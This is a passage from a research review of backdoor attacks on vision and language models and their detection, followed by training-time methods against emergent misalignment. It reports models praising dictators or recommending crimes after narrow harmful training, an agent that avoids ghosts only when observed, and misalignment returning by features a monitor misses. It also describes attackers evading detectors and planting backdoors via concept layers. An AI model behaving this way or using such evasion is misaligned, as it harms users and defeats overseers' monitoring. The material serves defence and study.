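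| Defence | BadNets, CIFAR-100 | C² Attack, CIFAR-100 | BadNets, Tiny-ImageNet | C² Attack, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.4% | 96.2% | 93.6% |
| ShrinkPad | 1.2% | 94.3% | 0.4% | 84.7% |
| Autoencoder | 3.1% | 93.9% | 2.7% | 80.6% |
| SCALE-UP | 0.3% | 92.6% | 0.8% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1% | 90.8% | 0.0% | 83.2% |
| ABL | 0.0% | 93.2% | 0.2% | 92.7% |

Some pixel-based triggers also survive cleaning. Refool, an attack that uses faint reflections like those in a window, still succeeded 75.1% of the time on CIFAR-100 after the autoencoder cleaned the images.

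Fine-tuning on clean images removed BadNets but hardly affected C² Attack, which is odd. Clean images that contain the trigger concept have correct labels, so they should teach the model that the concept doesn't imply the attacker's class, whereas no clean image contains the BadNets patch. One possible reason is that the backdoor causes only part of C² Attack's measured success. Hu and colleagues don't report how often an unpoisoned model would give the target label for the same images. On CIFAR-10, their defence tests appear to use "airplane" as both the trigger concept and the target class. If so, a model with no backdoor would score close to 100% just by recognising airplanes.

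Hu and colleagues also ran two detectors, SSL-Cleanse and DECREE, on ten backdoored models, each with a different trigger concept. Like Neural Cleanse, both detectors search for a small change to the image that would act as a trigger. SSL-Cleanse flagged one of the ten models and DECREE flagged none. The test included no clean models, so it could not measure a false-alarm rate.

### Checking the training data

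A defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples directly. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that filtering the data works against many attacks that falsify labels or use patches. Counting repeated phrases would easily reveal CTP, because at a poisoning rate of 1% the same phrase appears in about 300 of Flickr8k's 30,000 training captions.

C² Attack links a concept to a label without inserting a phrase. Suppose the concept is "mirror" and the label is "airplane". Of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the attacker relabels as "airplane" the 500 in which "mirror" is strongest. A defender who sorts the images by a "mirror" score similar to the attacker's would find the label "airplane" on nearly all of the top 500, compared with about 50 if mirrors and airplanes were unrelated.

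Wings and airplanes go together in clean data, so a strong link between a concept and a label does not prove poisoning. The defender would also have to check whether the label fits the picture, for example by classifying the picture with an untouched copy of CLIP. This would reveal a car labelled "airplane". Neither Shen and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tried such a check. ABL comes closest, but it evaluates examples by their loss and does not use concepts.

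### Comparing models

A customer often receives a model without its training data. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* considers an inspector who orders a model from a suspect company, specifying the data and the training method. The inspector then trains fewer than 30 reference models, some clean and some with backdoors, and measures how far the delivered model is from the clean ones. Because training involves chance, even clean models differ from each other, so the inspector uses the reference models to judge how much difference is normal.

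The inspector chooses the cut-off that maximises

J = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1.

A cut-off that flags 90% of the backdoored reference models and 5% of the clean ones has a J of 0.85. With the best distance measure, the method often separated the two groups completely, and it beat general-purpose detectors. But it assumes that the trigger images are unlike the model's normal inputs, such as photographs of landmarks given to a model that classifies something else. CTP and C² Attack use concepts already in the normal data, so the result may not apply to them.

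If the original model is public, a defender can examine what fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter language model. The best method subtracts the original weights from the new ones in each layer, finds the directions of largest change, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. This result measures how informative the lists are, because the researchers knew which word to look for, while a defender would have to recognise it.

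Other methods compare the two models' activations or output probabilities on ordinary text. These failed when the researchers trained the backdoored model to stay close to the original on inputs without the trigger. The weight comparison still detected this backdoor, but failed when the researchers rearranged the model's hidden units or restricted which layers could change.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. For example, one method ranked the trigger first or second in some backdoored models, but just as high in controls. The method had found something the model learned to recognize, which isn't enough to show that recognizing it causes any harm.

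### Reading concepts inside a model

Hu and colleagues examined CLIP's internal components for signs of the BadNets backdoor attack. They studied four attention heads, which combine information from different parts of an image, and listed the five concepts most associated with each head, once for images with the trigger patch and once for images without it. The two lists shared 17 of 20 concepts in the model trained on clean data, but only 6 in the backdoored model.

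A defender needs the trigger to make this comparison. Without it, they can only compare the backdoored model with a clean one on ordinary images, where the published lists share 13 of 20 concepts. Two clean models might differ by that much, but Hu and colleagues don't report a comparison between clean training runs. They also didn't repeat the analysis on C² Attack.

For language models, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large set. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives its loss as

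‖a − â‖² + λ·‖f‖₁,

where a is the original list of activations, â the reconstruction and f the list of features. The first term rewards accuracy and the second keeps most features at zero. Unlike a concept layer, a sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, and people interpret them afterwards.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a model in which a trigger switches the language of the reply. Individual features often separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but how well a feature did this was a poor guide to whether it caused the switch. Disabling selected features did suppress the switch. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) looks for backdoor features by running a clean and a backdoored model on the same triggered prompts, so like the first study, it starts from a known trigger.

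The defender must also trust the tool used to read the model's features. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, altered only the part of a sparse autoencoder that turns features back into activations. When they inserted the altered autoencoder into an unchanged language model, the model added unrequested code to its programs. This attack works only if the autoencoder's output goes back into the model, so a defender who only reads the features avoids it.

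### Do the stated reasons match the input?

Some defenders have access only to a model's outputs. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, studied language models that classify a text and give a short reason. Their test, called Groundedness Drift, measures how much of the reason comes from the text:

drift = 1 − max(G_word, G_clause).

G_word is the share of the reason's content words that also appear in the text, and G_clause is the reason's similarity to the closest clause. If a film review contains "superb acting" and the model gives that as its reason, all the words match and the drift is 0. If a trigger makes the model answer "negative" and give the reason "boring plot", which appears nowhere in the review, the drift is close to 1. The defender sets a cut-off for each predicted label using 256 clean examples.

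Liu and Zou tested the check on two models, using five classification tasks and four kinds of attack. Before the check, at least 98.7% of the attacks succeeded. In 37 of the 40 combinations, at most 1.9% both succeeded and passed the check. The check flagged at most 3.7% of clean texts. The worst result was for one attack on news articles, where 50.3% got through on one model and 1.0% on the other.

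The check became much weaker when the attacker also trained the model to give reasons that matched the text. On news articles, its AUROC fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Liu and Zou then added a second test, in which the model has to quote its evidence and the quotes alone have to lead to the same label. This raised AUROC to between 0.63 and 0.67. Even with a cut-off that flagged 10% of clean texts, 46% to 63% of attacks succeeded unnoticed.

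All of these attacks insert something into a text. Liu and Zou did not test triggers that are part of the text's natural content, such as its topic. An equivalent check on captions should catch CTP, because the inserted phrase doesn't match anything in a photograph of a dog.

### How far can the detection rates be trusted?

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence. Few papers reported how the defence affects a model with no backdoor.

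These gaps affected the results. On ImageNet-1K, only one defence that Abad and colleagues tested kept attack success near zero while leaving the model usable. The others failed to stop the attack or made the model too inaccurate to use. On CIFAR-100, an attack called Narcissus, which keeps the correct labels and blends its trigger into the image content, was especially hard to stop. The defences that reduced its success most also cut accuracy below 10%. The researchers used each defence's default settings, so careful tuning might have improved some results.

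The evidence on concept-level attacks has similar gaps. Hu and colleagues report that detectors missed C² Attack, but those detectors were built to find patches, and the images were small. Two studies, one by Liu and Zou and the other by Petrowitsch and colleagues, did test attackers who try to evade detection, and both found that evasion works.

A detector that catches nearly every backdoor can still raise mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) feed random numbers into the final part of an image classifier and check whether one class receives an abnormal share of the predictions. In tests on more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, their method caught 99.03% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 models in a public collection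 have backdoors. At these rates, the method would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 209 clean models, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

### Which checks could find CGUB?

Shen and colleagues ran no detector on CGUB, the backdoor they planted through a temporary concept layer. Their autoencoder test covered only CTP. Their closest thing to a detection test was a comparison of eight other labels, which showed that the attacked model also stopped naming many teddy bears and mice.

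CGUB changes only the connector, so several of the methods above would almost certainly miss it. The random probes of Yu and colleagues would give the same result as on a clean model, and comparing the language model's weights would show no change. A defender could try to translate the connector's changed weights into words, as Petrowitsch and colleagues do for language models, but they tested no models that process images. Their lists also show words that fine-tuning promotes, whereas CGUB suppresses a word.

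A defender could look for photographs in which CLIP detects a cat but no caption mentions one. Searching for false captions would not reveal the attack, because its data contains none.

Checking the model's stated reasons might not reveal the backdoor, even if the model gives them when asked. If it calls a cat a dog and cites soft fur and pointed ears, those reasons still fit the picture. A better test would compare the caption with labels from an independent image classifier. Examining the model's internal concepts might also work, since the attack trains the model to lower activations for attributes such as soft fur. A defender could train probes for these attributes on a trusted copy of the model and check whether they give lower readings on the delivered model. But because of leakage, the probes might not match the units in the attacker's concept layer.

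The most practical check may be to show a trusted model and the delivered model photographs of many different things, and compare how often each model omits each word. In the weakest CGUB result for "cat", the attacked model omitted the word for 34.1% of the test photographs, compared with 4.0% for a clean model. With 50 photographs of cats, that is about 17 omissions instead of 2. Flagging any word omitted 10 or more times would catch the attack about 99% of the time. If omissions are independent, this rule would wrongly flag a word with a normal omission rate of 4% less than once in 10,000 tests.

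Each word would need its own cut-off. The clean model in Shen and colleagues' comparison failed to mention 47% of candles and 52% of teddy bears, so 10 omissions in 50 would not be evidence of a backdoor for those words. The defender would also need several clean models fine-tuned on similar data, like the inspector's reference models, to learn how much each word normally varies. The target must also be on the list, with enough photographs to test it. A hospital might have only five x-rays showing a rare finding, and two omissions among five could easily be chance.

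## Can steering concepts during training prevent unwanted behaviour?

CGUB lowered a model's activations for selected concepts during training, and the finished model often stopped using a particular word. A developer could use the same kind of intervention to keep a model from learning an unwanted behaviour from its training data.

Most tests of this idea concern emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. The best-known training set contains 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that a model trained on it may praise dictators or recommend crimes when nobody has mentioned code. The effect largely disappears if the same code is presented as material for a security course, so the model seems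 to learn something about the kind of author who would write such code. Researchers usually have another language model grade the answers, and count an answer as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

### Removing a direction

At each layer, a language model computes a list of activations h. A concept often corresponds to a direction v in the space of possible activations, and h·v measures how active it is. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes this component every time the model processes a training example:

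h′ = h − (h·v)v,

where v has length 1. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the later layers receive (0, 4). They can't use the concept, and changing h along v makes no difference to the loss, so no gradient flows back along that direction. After training, the developer stops removing the component and runs the model normally.

Casademunt and colleagues look for directions with a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. They then remove the ones linked to the unwanted behaviour. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that this reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

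Drake and Eberstadt computed v more simply, as the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They removed this one direction while training a general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. After training, 2.0% of the model's coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction instead. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the control, so it kept most of the narrow skill. Each figure comes from a single training run.

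Nadaf's version had a larger effect but also more serious drawbacks. A 14-billion-parameter model processed the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the activations came from the description. During training, removing a small set of directions found this way cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

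But the narrow behaviour the model was trained on also fell, from 90% to zero. That behaviour was giving reckless advice, so it may depend on the same directions. Nadaf also scored it on the same alignment scale as the main result, so anything that raised alignment everywhere would automatically lower the measured rate of this behaviour. The experiment therefore can't show how much useful learning the method would block.

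Other uses of the technique have had mixed results. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tried to remove the traces that training on a narrow topic leaves in a model's activations. Ablation reduced them modestly, but they remained substantial in every model. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) blocked sparse autoencoder features while fine-tuning a medical model, much as CBDebug removed shortcuts. Predictions improved when the blocked features were tied to artefacts in the records, but got worse when the same number of features related to mortality were blocked instead.

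### Adding the unwanted trait

Preventative steering, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2025, takes the opposite approach and adds the unwanted trait during training. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe how to make the necessary "persona vector". The model answers a set of questions under an "evil" instruction and again under a "helpful" one. The vector e is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of answers:

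e = mean(h, evil) − mean(h, helpful).

During training, the later layers receive

h′ = h + α·e,

where α sets the strength. The developer removes the vector after training.

A simple case shows why adding a trait during training can keep the model from learning it. Let a be the trait activation that the weights produce, with a = 0 before training. Suppose the model fits the harmful training data best when its later layers receive a value of 5, so the loss is (received value − 5)²/2. The table shows the value of a after training.

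| Intervention during training | Later layers receive | Final value of a |
|---|---|---|
| None | a | 5 |
| Add 5 | a + 5 | 0 |
| Subtract 4 | a − 4 | 9 |
| Remove the component | 0 | 0 |

Adding 5 supplies the full amount needed to fit the data, so training leaves a at zero. Subtracting 4 causes training to change the weights to compensate, and once the developer stops subtracting, the model has more of the trait than it would have had without the intervention. Removing the component also leaves a at zero, but because no gradient reaches it. The loss then stays high unless the model can fit the data another way.

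Drake and Eberstadt observed this kind of compensation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misaligned direction. Misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%, averaged over three runs, but was only 15% to 19% with steering along random directions. They conclude that removing a direction can backfire when the training data is openly harmful. However, they subtracted a fixed vector, whereas Nadaf removed the component entirely and eliminated misalignment from bad advice. The two results are compatible if only subtraction causes compensation, though the models and training methods also differed.

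Kaczér and colleagues tested preventative steering on a 7-billion-parameter model with four harmful datasets. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to unrelated questions and how often the model gave harmful answers of the kind it was trained on.

| Training data | Unrelated questions, ordinary | Unrelated questions, steered | Trained behaviour, ordinary | Trained behaviour, steered |
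|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

Misalignment on unrelated questions fell by an average of 96.6%. On three of the four datasets, the model also learned much less of the trained behaviour. Steering did not reduce performance on harmless tasks. For example, accuracy on questions in Faroese was 48.8% with steering and 41.6% without.

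The method failed in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. This training normally raised a smaller model's accuracy on maths problems from 66.3% to 90.7%. With a weak "evil" vector added, accuracy after training was 66.0%, and with the strength used in the other experiments it fell to 38.3%. A likely reason is that the vector also changes the answers the model generates, so it has fewer good ones to learn from.

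A much simpler method worked almost as well as steering. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% of ordinary training examples, choosing those with answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. This cut misalignment by 94.3% and preserved the trained behaviour on all four datasets. In a test with randomly chosen examples, mixing them in didn't disrupt reinforcement learning. The trained models' answers were less coherent than with steering, but more coherent than after ordinary training on the harmful data. A developer who already has a suitable collection of ordinary examples may therefore not need to edit activations.

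### Confining what the model learns

Ablation and steering change the activations that later layers receive. Gradient routing leaves them alone and controls which parts of the network learn from each example. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by changing the rule that passes gradients backwards through the network. If v is the output of one unit and u stands for each unit that receives it, the modified gradient is

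g(v) = Σᵤ αᵤ(x) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v.

The developer chooses αᵤ(x) for each connection and each example x. A value of 1 gives ordinary training, and 0 stops the example from changing anything through that connection. Suppose a prediction is the sum of two modules, A + B, and an example about viruses would normally raise both by 0.3. If the developer blocks the gradient to A, only B rises. Once B holds what the model learns about viruses, the developer can delete B.

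To test this, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and directed the gradients from 20 words and word fragments related to virology to a small set of units. Deleting those units initially raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by 1.69 on the hazardous biology text they wanted the model to forget, so the effect was not selective. A short round of training on web text repaired most of the general damage. They then trained the model on two of the biology texts to see whether the knowledge would return. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology text, but only 0.03 above it on web text.

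Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoid some of this damage by switching off the removable part whenever the model trains on examples known to be harmless, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. They used the method to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, their model had less of this knowledge than models trained without the biology articles. The drawback was equivalent to losing about 5% of the computation used for training.

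The removal was also hard to reverse. The model needed 350 steps of further training to relearn biology, compared with 50 for a model treated with a conventional unlearning method. A model that had never trained on articles about biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 350, so routing matched strict filtering on this measure. All these models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured how well they predicted text, not whether they could do anything dangerous.

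### Comparison with a concept layer

The table compares the three methods with a concept layer on what they need, what they leave behind, what else they change and how far their effects spread.

| Method | Labels needed | Left at deployment | Side effects found | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept layer | Concept labels for the training examples | The layer, unless someone removes it | Suppressing "cat" also affected "teddy bear" and "mouse" | Suppressed "cat" in new photographs |
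| Ablation | None for the data, but someone must pick the directions | Changed weights only | Sometimes blocks the trained task | Unrelated questions |
| Preventative steering | A description of the trait | Changed weights only | Changes how often the model refuses harmful requests | Unrelated questions |
| Gradient routing | Labels for part of the target data | The network without the deleted part | Slightly worse on ordinary text | Related words and unlabelled examples |

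Preventative steering needs the fewest labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a short plain-language description of a trait is enough to extract its vector automatically. A concept layer needs many more labels, but its units have names from the start, whereas the meaning of a direction found by ablation or steering must be established by testing.

The second column of the table matters because a clean architecture doesn't guarantee that the unwanted behaviour is gone. Inoculation prompting resembles preventative steering but adds the trait through an instruction, such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant", instead of a vector. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) notes that restoring or paraphrasing the instruction after training can bring the broad misalignment back. A similar test for preventative steering would add the vector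 to the finished model. It would also need to add the vector to the original model for comparison, because this kind of vector can make even the original misbehave.

Developers can easily miss side effects if they test only general ability. In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) examined the method's side effects on harmless data and recommended it because it preserves scores on a broad knowledge test. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) confirmed that those scores barely changed, but also measured how often models complied with harmful requests. They trained three models on data that encouraged hallucination (making things up) while adding a hallucination vector. The table shows how often the models hallucinated and how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded.

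| Model | Harmful requests, no steering | Harmful requests, strongest steering | Hallucination, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination, its target. This side effect was welcome here, perhaps because the training data had weakened refusals and steering counteracted that. But when Tang and colleagues steered Llama against sycophancy, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, although the model did better on another safety test. These are single runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

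The audit also found that steering suppressed the target trait much less than in Kaczér and colleagues' study, which reported near-total reductions. Tang and colleagues' training data directly taught the trait they wanted to suppress, while Kaczér and colleagues measured whether harmful behaviour learned from narrow training spread to other subjects. Steering may be better at preventing that spread than at preventing a model from learning what every training example demonstrates.

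Studies disagree about how well a direction found on one dataset works on others. Nadaf extracted directions for four subjects from the same unmodified model and found an average overlap of 0.51, where identical directions would score 1 and random ones 0.0008. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from models already misaligned by training on different data. After correcting for the fact that activations vary much more in some directions than in others, they found similarities of only 0.03 to 0.27. The results may differ because prompting one model to play a reckless speaker produces more uniform directions than training on different kinds of harm.

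The weaker overlap matters in practice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), removing the misalignment direction found in a model trained on insecure code increased misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice, although removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. A defender who doesn't know what harmful data a customer will use could therefore choose the wrong direction and make misalignment worse.

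Gradient routing can also work on related text that wasn't labelled. When Cloud and colleagues directed the gradients for the word "California" to a single activation, that activation also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They suggest that once part of a network is useful for a subject, the model also uses it for related text, which leaves other parts under less pressure to learn the subject. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect by removing Spanish from a bilingual model after leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The remaining network had learned only about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens.

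### Does training against a readout make it unreliable?

Researchers also use internal directions and features to monitor a model. A common objection to using them in training is that the model may learn to keep the reading low without giving up the behaviour. Suppose a behaviour has strength a + b, the training data favours a strength of 5, and a monitor reads only a. A developer who penalises the reading minimises

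(a + b − 5)²/2 + λa²/2.

The loss is lowest when a = 0 and b = 5. The monitor then reads zero, but the behaviour is as strong as before. The penalty helps only if b is harder to learn than a, and even then perhaps only for a while.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, provide the most direct evidence. They compared a normal model with one they had deliberately misaligned, and used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features that could both cause and repair the misbehaviour. They then trained the normal model on harmful data with an added penalty,

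λ · Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²,

where zₖ is the activation of feature k and zₖ⁰ its value in the original model. This covers features that rise with misalignment, and a mirrored term covers those that fall. CGUB has a very similar loss term, which serves to plant a fault.

Averaged over six subjects, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% and the trained behaviour by 4% after one pass through the data, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. In the researchers' tests, the penalty also gave a better balance between safety and learning than preventative steering. When training continued for more passes, however, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty.

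Ustaomeroglu and Qu traced the return of misalignment to features that the penalty didn't cover. Misalignment came back even when they froze all the later layers, so those layers had not learned to work around the penalty. It disappeared when they replaced the activations at the penalised layer with the original model's, so the cause was already present at that layer. They searched the same layer again and found other features that could steer the misbehaviour, and penalising those as well kept misalignment lower. A monitor limited to the original 20 features would probably have missed the change.

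This result supports part of the objection. The features seem to have kept their meaning, since the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well throughout training, although that is only a rough check. But quiet features were no longer reliable evidence that the model was not misaligned. If a developer repeats the search for features after training, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did, the new search may find what the old list misses. This requires the developer to suspect misalignment or have examples of it, because the method compares a misaligned model with a normal one.

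Some researchers reply that training can influence a model's internals without rewarding the model for a low reading. Cloud and colleagues argue that gradient routing does this, because it leaves the loss unchanged. They tested the argument on an agent that should move through a small grid to a diamond, not a ghost. The reward differed between the two only in some episodes, and the agent received information about which squares were under observation. An agent trained in the ordinary way learned to avoid ghosts when observed and to visit nearby ones otherwise.

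The researchers used gradient routing to train one module on observed visits to diamonds and another on observed visits to ghosts, then used only the diamond module. This agent performed better than the alternatives with as few as 1% of squares observed. The experiment shows that routing can prevent a model from exploiting gaps in supervision, but the setting was very simple, and the researchers supervised behaviour rather than an internal readout.

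Ablation and preventative steering don't penalise a reading either. But ablation leaves the harmful data in place, so the model may still learn the behaviour through other directions. Steering reduces the training pressure to learn it at all, provided the added vector already produces the behaviour that the data would train in. With either method, the original direction may not remain a good monitor.

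A stronger check is to try to restore the behaviour. Nadaf edited the weights of a misaligned model after training to remove the directions linked to misalignment, then added those directions to its activations in increasing doses. If the edit had removed the behaviour, restoring it should have taken a larger dose than in the unedited model. It took the same dose, which suggests the edit left the disposition in place. Nadaf did not run this test on the model protected during training, so the result applies only to weight editing.

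### Why few examples help both sides

Defenders often lack examples of the behaviour they most want to prevent, because real cases may be rare and collecting or creating them can be dangerous. A method that starts from a description or a few labelled cases lets a developer act before the behaviour appears. Nadaf extracted the directions before training any misaligned model, and removing them still prevented misalignment.

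The same directions could also cause harm. When Nadaf added them to the activations of the original model, which had never trained on harmful data, the share of misaligned answers rose the more strongly they were added, reaching 45.4%. Random directions did not have this effect. These additions were temporary, but CGUB shows that an attacker can write a concept edit into the weights. Drake and Eberstadt's steering experiment also shows that changing the training procedure can double the misalignment caused by the same data.

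An attacker who needs fewer harmful examples leaves less evidence. As with CGUB, auditing the training data won't reveal what the training code did, such as adding a vector to the activations and later removing it. The defender also has to guess which concepts need protection, because only the attacker knows which one will be changed.
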